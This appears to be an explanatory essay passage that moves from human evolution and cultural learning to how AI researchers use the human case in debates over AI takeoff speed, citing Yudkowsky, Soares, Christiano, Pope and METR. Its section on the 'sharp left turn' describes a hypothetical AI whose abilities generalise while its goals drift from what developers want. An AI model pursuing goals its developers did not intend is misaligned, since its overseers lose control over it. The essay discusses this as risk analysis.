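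But Neanderthals never spread as widely as modern humans, and they disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of our arrival in Europe. Klein would say that they lacked our new ability. A cultural explanation is that they lived in small, isolated groups and so had fewer people to learn from. Their brains were as large as ours but longer and less rounded, so they may not have had the same abilities. A species can also die out for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as inbreeding or bad luck. The Neanderthals make it hard to believe that brain size alone explains human success, but we can't tell from their extinction what else was needed.

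### Why farming took so long

People with brains as large as ours lived for nearly 290,000 years before anyone farmed, or about 96 percent of our species' existence. A brain of that size is therefore not enough to produce farming, let alone writing, though earlier people may have been capable of both.

People began farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within several thousand years. Their ancestors had been apart for tens of thousands of years, so a new mutation can't have been responsible everywhere, and the ability must have been present before they separated. Climate better explains the timing. During the last ice age the weather was colder, drier and much less predictable from decade to decade, so crops would often have failed. Foragers with plenty of game also had little reason to take up such hard work. Grinding stones, which are very useful for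 living on grain, are far older than farms.

Writing is an even clearer example of how an ability can go unused for a very long time. Most societies never invented it, but children from any of them can learn to read at an ordinary school. Such delays undermine Klein's assumption that a technology should appear soon after people become capable of it.

### Into forests and deserts

*Homo erectus* had left Africa by about 1.8 million years ago with a brain roughly half the size of ours, so leaving did not require a modern brain. Modern humans also made several early journeys out of Africa. *Environmental conditions associated with initial northern expansion of anatomically modern humans* cites evidence that they reached Europe by about 210,000 years ago, south-western Asia by 177,000 and China by 100,000 to 80,000. These early migrants left few or no living descendants, and people outside Africa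 today get most of their ancestry from a later migration.

Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, tested whether the kinds of environments people lived in changed over time. They gathered data on 479 layers from African archaeological sites, dated to between 120,000 and 14,000 years ago, and used climate simulations to estimate the temperature, rainfall and vegetation at each place and time. They then compared a statistical model that assumed people always lived in the same kinds of conditions with one that allowed those conditions to change. Because recent sites are more common, they drew 100 samples with sites spread evenly over time. The model that allowed change did better in 91 of them.

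From about 70,000 years ago, people moved further into the forests of western and central Africa and into deserts. By the time of the main migration out of Africa, about 50,000 years ago, they were used to a much wider range of conditions. A second expansion began about 29,000 years ago and eventually took them into every African ecosystem.

The evidence from forests is limited, because only two of the dated layers came from tropical rainforest, where bones decay quickly and archaeologists have dug less. Sampling evenly over time doesn't correct for this. But a second set of climate simulations produced a similar pattern, and a wider range of habitats would explain why the later migrants succeeded where earlier ones had failed.

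Hallett and colleagues doubt that a single invention or a leap in intelligence caused the expansion, because complex weapons and symbolic objects are older than the expansion. They suggest that water storage, deliberate burning of vegetation and a more varied diet may have helped. Andrea Manica, a member of the team, told The New York Times (2025) that people were moving more and exchanging more ideas. In Henrich's model, such contact would give each person more people to learn from. But the study measured where people lived, not how often groups met, so the increase in contact remains a plausible guess.

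The migrants adapted to new environments gradually. *The Persian plateau served as hub for Homo sapiens* concludes that people left Africa 70,000 to 60,000 years ago but did not spread across all of Eurasia until about 45,000 years ago, and that many probably lived on the Persian plateau in between. People reached high northern latitudes by 32,000 years ago and North America by 16,000 years ago, if not earlier. They could not have learned how to live on the tundra in African forests and deserts, but they may have brought techniques they could modify and a habit of learning about new places.

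### Birds in unfamiliar countries

Birds released in foreign countries show that a bigger brain helps an animal that has no inherited knowledge of its surroundings. In *Big brains, enhanced cognition and response of birds to novel environment* (2005), Sol, Duncan and colleagues examined more than 600 such introductions and found that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. Researchers have since found the same pattern in mammals. *Smart Moves* reports it in reptiles and amphibians, except in Australasia, where species with smaller brains did better, possibly because food is scarce there and a large brain uses too much energy.

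The benefit seems to come at least partly from inventing new behaviour. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Big-brained alien birds tend to occur climatic niche shifts*, link larger brains and behavioural innovation to a greater tendency to move into climates unlike those of a species' native range. But a large brain isn't the only solution. *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats* notes that grouse live all year in places with harsh, changeable weather without having especially large brains.

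We also can't always tell whether difficult environments produced large brains or animals with large brains moved into them. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, compared over 1,200 species and found that larger brains were more common in variable environments, but could not rule out either possibility. The bird introductions avoid this problem because the birds' brain sizes had evolved before people moved them.

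These studies are the best evidence from other animals that raw intelligence helps a species settle in new places, and intelligence probably helped *Homo erectus* do so too. But the studies can't explain why humans began to occupy more habitats 70,000 years ago, when their brains had not recently grown. A bird released in a new country may also need no technology if it can find food and avoid predators, whereas Burke and Wills needed to process a poisonous plant.

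### Cooking, clothing and boats

Techniques passed down by learning replaced some genetic adaptations and caused others. Slicing meat and pounding roots with stone tools makes them much easier to chew, so early humans no longer needed such large teeth and jaws, and both shrank. Their guts also seem to have become smaller between about 2 and 1.8 million years ago. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that richer food made a smaller gut possible and that the energy saved helped feed a larger brain.

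Cooking would have had similar effects, but the gut shrank about a million years before the first firm evidence of cooking. Either hominins cooked far earlier than we can show, or cutting, pounding and eating more meat were enough at first. Once their teeth and guts had shrunk, hominins could no longer easily return to a diet of tough, raw plants. Key treats this as a case of gene-culture coevolution.

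Hands may have evolved in the same way. A 1.42-million-year-old hand bone from *Homo erectus* has a small projection that stabilises the middle of the palm when someone grips or strikes a heavy object. Chimpanzees lack this projection. Hand-axes are slightly older than this bone, but *Homo erectus* hand fossils are so rare that we can't tell whether the projection made hand-axes possible or evolved because people used them.

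Clothing is a clearer case of technology taking the place of genetic change. A naked adult at rest starts using extra energy to keep warm when the air cools to about 27 °C, so nobody could survive an Arctic winter without clothes, shelter and fire. People had bone awls for piercing hides by about 80,000 years ago and eyed needles by 45,000. These tools helped them settle in cold places without evolving thick fur. Boats let people cross the sea without evolving to swim better. Hominins had reached some islands by 870,000 years ago, perhaps by accident, but people were exploring the open ocean by about 50,000 years ago.

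Genes kept changing where technology offered little protection. Tibetans have a gene variant that helps them live in thin air, a problem that clothing and tools couldn't solve. Greenland's Inuit have variants that affect how the body handles fat, and these probably spread because their ancestors ate so much seal and fish. West African farmers cleared forest for crops, which gave malaria-carrying mosquitoes more places to breed. The sickle-cell variant then became more common because one copy partly protects against malaria, even though two copies cause serious illness.

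## What the human case is used to argue about AI progress

AI researchers disagree about how suddenly AI will become much more powerful, and some of them treat human evolution as the best precedent. Their argument has four premises:

1. Modest changes to an ape's brain were enough to produce a human brain.
2. Humans became vastly more powerful than other apes.
3. They did so mainly because their brains were better.
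4. AI development resembles human evolution in the ways that matter.

If all four premises are true, a modest change to an AI could also make it vastly more powerful, perhaps with little warning. The evidence for the first premise is good, since human brains are built like other primate brains but have more neurons. The second is obviously true today, but people with modern-sized brains foraged for nearly 290,000 years before anyone farmed. Proponents of the raw-intelligence and cultural explanations disagree about the third. In most of their replies, AI researchers dispute the third or fourth premise.

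### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) compared an AI that can improve its own design to a nuclear reactor. Splitting atoms release neutrons that split other atoms, and the reaction grows only if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron. Similarly, an AI's progress speeds up if each improvement it makes to itself allows more than one further improvement of the same size, and dies out if each allows less than one. Yudkowsky expected a sufficiently advanced AI to be far above this threshold, and thought it might become superintelligent within years, days or even seconds.

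Yudkowsky cites fossils as part of the evidence that intelligence did not become ever harder to improve during human evolution. If it had, each step should have taken much longer than the one before. But going from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus*, an earlier hominin, to *Homo erectus*. He admits the comparison is crude, because it depends on which fossils one chooses.

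A better argument starts from the fact that the human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, selection should have favored a smaller brain, leaving the saved energy for other uses. Instead, hominin brains kept growing, so Yudkowsky infers that better designs made extra brain tissue more valuable.

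Population genetics also limits how small the benefits could have been. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a population of *N* individuals, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage has a 6 percent chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. Reducing the advantage to 0.03 percent lowers the chance to 0.06 percent and lengthens the time to 87,500 generations, more than a third of the generations since our split from chimpanzees. If improvements to the brain had soon come to offer almost no advantage, its evolution would have stalled.

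These arguments are fairly good evidence that better brains continued to be useful, but they don't show what the brains were useful for. In the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, brains grew because larger ones could hold more knowledge, much of it learned from others. An AI that improved itself alone would not necessarily benefit in the same way.

Yudkowsky took a version of this objection seriously. If writing or a larger population explains part of the moon landing, better brains explain less of it. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once, an AI that learns from human texts may already be past it. Yudkowsky replied that humans may have barely crossed it. We pass on what we know slowly, through speech and writing, whereas AIs might copy themselves and transfer whole skills. This is a reasonable answer, but the argument then depends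 on AIs having abilities that humans lack, and the human case is not evidence for that.

### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities suddenly generalise to fields far from its training but its *alignment* (how well its goals match what its developers want) does not. The AI might master physics and bioengineering without training on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. It would not have to rewrite its own code, since humans outdid other animals without redesigning their brains.

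Soares expects alignment to fail because the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not goals. An engineer with a false belief about metal will build bridges that fall down, whatever the bridges are for. His example for goals is again evolution. Natural selection favoured apes whose hunger and desire for sex led them to leave many descendants. When those descendants became able to reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their main goal, and they invented condoms.

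Quintin Pope objects that this is the wrong comparison because each modern person's brain learns from the beginning in a modern environment. A modern person is therefore closer to a new training run than to a trained AI in an unfamiliar situation, which would be like an ancient forager moved to a city. Others doubt that alignment failed at all, given that there are about eight billion humans and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

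Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, answers Pope's objection with a different analogy in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He imagines a designer who built humans 100,000 years ago, gave them a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain so that they would survive and reproduce, and then left. On returning today, the designer would find people drinking cola, playing video games and taking drugs to suppress their appetites. These people still have the original drives, but they have used their knowledge to create choices the designer never considered. Byrnes thinks an AI that kept inventing things could surprise its developers in the same way. He acknowledges that the analogy is weaker if developers supervise the AI throughout.

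Yudkowsky and Soares still use the human case to argue for sudden gains in ability. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they treat the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence of at least one threshold. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and no extra "engineering" module explains why only humans went to the moon. But accumulating culture could also explain why humans needed no such module. They point out that our ancestors' brains grew gradually, so any threshold was in what those brains could do rather than in how they changed.

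### Whether developers select for the right thing

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Paul Christiano considers the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a *fast takeoff*, a sudden rise in AI's power, but still a weak one. If AI developed as apes did, a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would be like a chimpanzee, and nearly useless. Christiano thinks AI will be different because evolution hardly selected chimpanzees for technology or culture, while developers select AI for usefulness all along. He therefore expects the slightly worse AI to be almost as useful as the very powerful one. Because a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build first, he expects weaker AIs to transform the world before the very powerful one arrives.

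Christiano therefore predicted a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this would require growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

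In a debate with Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky answered that nobody had selected humans for usefulness either. Selection for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other people had produced brains that could also build nuclear power stations. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, Yudkowsky concluded that small changes to a brain can give it abilities in many new fields at once. In his view, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work but far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world.

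Humans developed nuclear engineering without new genes for it, but they needed a great deal of knowledge passed down from earlier generations. Nicaraguan home signers had fully human brains, yet they could not reliably count ten objects. A small genetic change may have made our brains able to master many subjects without providing the necessary knowledge. An AI that can already learn from human texts might therefore gain less from the same kind of change than humans did.

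Richard Ngo makes a different objection to Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that even if developers want useful AIs, they might overlook a simple improvement for a long time, as evolution perhaps did. For example, AI researchers largely neglected neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in *Perceptrons* (1969). Ngo gave only a 30 percent chance that developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful change.

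Ngo gives three reasons why AI may be more prone to such oversights than other technologies. First, computing power keeps growing while an idea goes unnoticed, so the idea may have a bigger effect when somebody tries it. Second, an automatic process adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, and developers understand the result poorly. Third, developers may know which ability they want but have no good way to train it, so they might train an AI on tasks that are easy to score and hope it also improves at others.

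A commenter who sided with Christiano compared evolution to a physics student who suddenly needs abstract algebra and learns it quickly. Someone who looked only at the student's algebra would see a sudden leap and miss the steady progress in physics. On this view, evolution did not overlook culture, because it was never selecting for it. The comparison counters the claim that developers are as careless as evolution, but not Ngo's third reason. A developer who trains an AI on easily scored tasks is also selecting for something other than general usefulness.

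Ngo also gives a reason to expect gradual progress. An animal has to do everything it needs to survive, whereas people can do the tasks an AI does badly. An AI may therefore be useful long before it can do a whole job alone.

### Learning that AI training throws away

According to Pope, human abilities rose suddenly because culture began to preserve learning that had been lost when individuals died. AI training has no comparable loss, so Pope concludes that the human case is no evidence of how suddenly AI will advance. To reproduce that sudden rise, a company would have to use billions of times more computing power on short-lived learners than on the outer search that shapes them, then delete each learner.

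Companies spend most of their computing power on a few large training runs. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much computing power as the final run. Researchers have tried training methods with an inner and an outer loop, including one that used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner loop. Others later got about the same performance after removing nearly all of that inner loop.

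Companies often train new models from scratch, but reusing earlier work would save little computing if each model uses ten times as much as the last. All the earlier models together would then have used only about 11 percent as much as the newest one.

Pope does not rule out a fast takeoff, because AIs might speed up AI research or collect their own data much faster than human scientists can. Pope expects either process to be less abrupt than the human case and easier to study in advance. Pope also thinks most current alignment methods should keep working, because they have already survived many improvements that human researchers made.

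Jan Kulveit replied that we don't understand the human case well enough to dismiss it. If the decisive event was the start of cultural evolution, as Kulveit suspects, something similar might happen among AIs. Kulveit is equally sceptical of anyone who uses evolution to draw confident conclusions about sudden AI progress.

Kulveit also argued that AI training is wasteful. In 2023, anyone could explain something new to GPT-4, but the model no longer had that information in the next conversation. In this respect, each conversation was like the life of an animal without culture. A company could run millions of conversations at once and keep almost nothing from them.

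*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* argues that progress requires producing ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them indefinitely, and that Pope considered only one of these. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without any new data, because they can usually tell whether an idea makes sense. Byrnes thought the AI models available in early 2025 could produce ideas but could not select and accumulate them to any significant extent.

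Byrnes expects future AIs to have all three abilities, and guesses that the change will take longer than a single training run but perhaps only a couple of years. Byrnes's later *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) predicts that a new kind of AI that needs far less computing power will arrive suddenly, and cites the human brain as proof that such a design is possible. The brain proves that a machine can learn a great deal with modest resources, but it is much weaker evidence that researchers will discover an equally efficient design suddenly, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the brain.

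### What AI systems now keep and share

Kulveit's test would often give a different result today. Since 2024, ChatGPT has been able to save information from one conversation and use it in another. Programming agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer, can also leave notes in files for later sessions. These notes do some of what writing does for people, but the system has to reread them each time. They do not change the model's *weights*, the numbers that store what it learned in training.

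A skill stored in a model's weights spreads far more easily than any human skill, because once training has produced it, the company can copy the weights exactly. Companies also train new models on text that older models wrote. The bottleneck is getting what a model learns during use into the weights.

Keeping and sharing ideas doesn't help much unless an AI can also tell which ones are good. In mathematics, a computer program can check every step of a formal proof, which makes it much easier to select the good ideas.

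No such program exists for economics, military strategy or running a business. Byrnes thinks progress in fields like these depends heavily on judgement. Byrnes sees some truth in the objection that people have also made little progress in them, but considers it much too strong. A culture whose members judged ideas badly would accumulate many mistakes, however well they copied one another, so choosing good ideas is a separate obstacle from passing them on.

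### Evolution and a lifetime as yardsticks

Some forecasters have used human evolution to estimate how much computing power AI will need, rather than how suddenly it will advance. The best known of these forecasts, Ajeya Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), combined six estimates based on biology. The lowest treats a human childhood and youth as a training run. A brain that performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 10<sup>24</sup> in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The highest is roughly 10<sup>41</sup> operations, the total for the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries over about a billion years.

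The two figures differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, so the forecast depended heavily on how much weight Cotra gave to each. Cotra's central estimate was that training an AI capable of transforming the world would become affordable around 2050, revised in 2022 to about 2040.

In 2021 Yudkowsky objected that brains and computers use their operations so differently that we learn little from matching the totals. Planes and birds both fly, but they use very different amounts of energy. Better methods also reduce the computing a task requires, by an amount nobody can infer from biology.

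Even the highest figure may not be a safe upper limit. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that intelligent observers can exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. If evolving intelligence required enormous luck, we would still find ourselves on one of the lucky planets, and repeating a billion years of evolution might usually produce nothing like us.

The evidence on culture raises a different problem for the lifetime estimate. A person's 32 years of learning depend on languages, numbers and techniques that earlier people developed. The 10<sup>24</sup> operations do not include those people's work, so the estimate is a poor measure of what it takes to produce an educated adult from nothing. This matters less for an AI trained on human texts, which inherits much of the same knowledge.

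Both extremes now look unhelpful. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, some 20 times the lifetime figure, yet GPT-4 fell well short of a skilled adult at many tasks. Today's models are much more capable, and training them took less than a trillionth of the evolutionary figure. Counting neurons works no better, because an African elephant has about three times as many as a person, most of them in a part of the brain that helps to coordinate movement.

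### The pace of progress in 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

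Christiano would expect steady doubling, but it is not strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view. In their debate, Yudkowsky said that one can always find something that changed smoothly before a sudden event. An AI's score might rise steadily until it crossed a threshold that made it far more dangerous.

The usefulness of weaker AIs is better evidence for Christiano's view. Even the best models in METR's tests fail about half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person 27 hours, but an AI that succeeds half the time is already useful. By contrast, no chimpanzee can do a tenth of an engineer's job. AI development therefore differs from the human case on the point Christiano considered most important, although the world economy has not come close to doubling in four years.

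AI is also speeding up AI research, as Pope said it might. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

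A twofold increase is consistent with every side's view. The more important question is whether each gain makes the next one come sooner, and by how much. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. The total time then stays under 7.2 months however many doublings there are, so abilities would shoot up within the year until something stopped them. If each doubling takes only 10 percent less time than the last, the limit is 36 months. If every doubling takes 3.6 months, there is no such limit, and abilities keep growing about tenfold a year. One comparison between two periods isn't enough to determine which of these is closest to the truth.

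A sudden gain across many unrelated fields, without new training data or much more computing power, would favour Yudkowsky and Soares over Christiano and Pope. The gain would be stronger evidence if it included work that no program can score, such as choosing which research question to pursue. If AIs improve quickly only where developers can check the answers, that would fit Pope's view that abilities spread as far as the training does.

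Letting AI systems update their weights with what they learn during use, with no other change, could settle the dispute between Pope and Kulveit. If Pope is right that training wastes little, the systems should improve at about the rate they do now. A sudden leap would mean that the systems had been discarding something very valuable, as Pope thinks animals did before culture.
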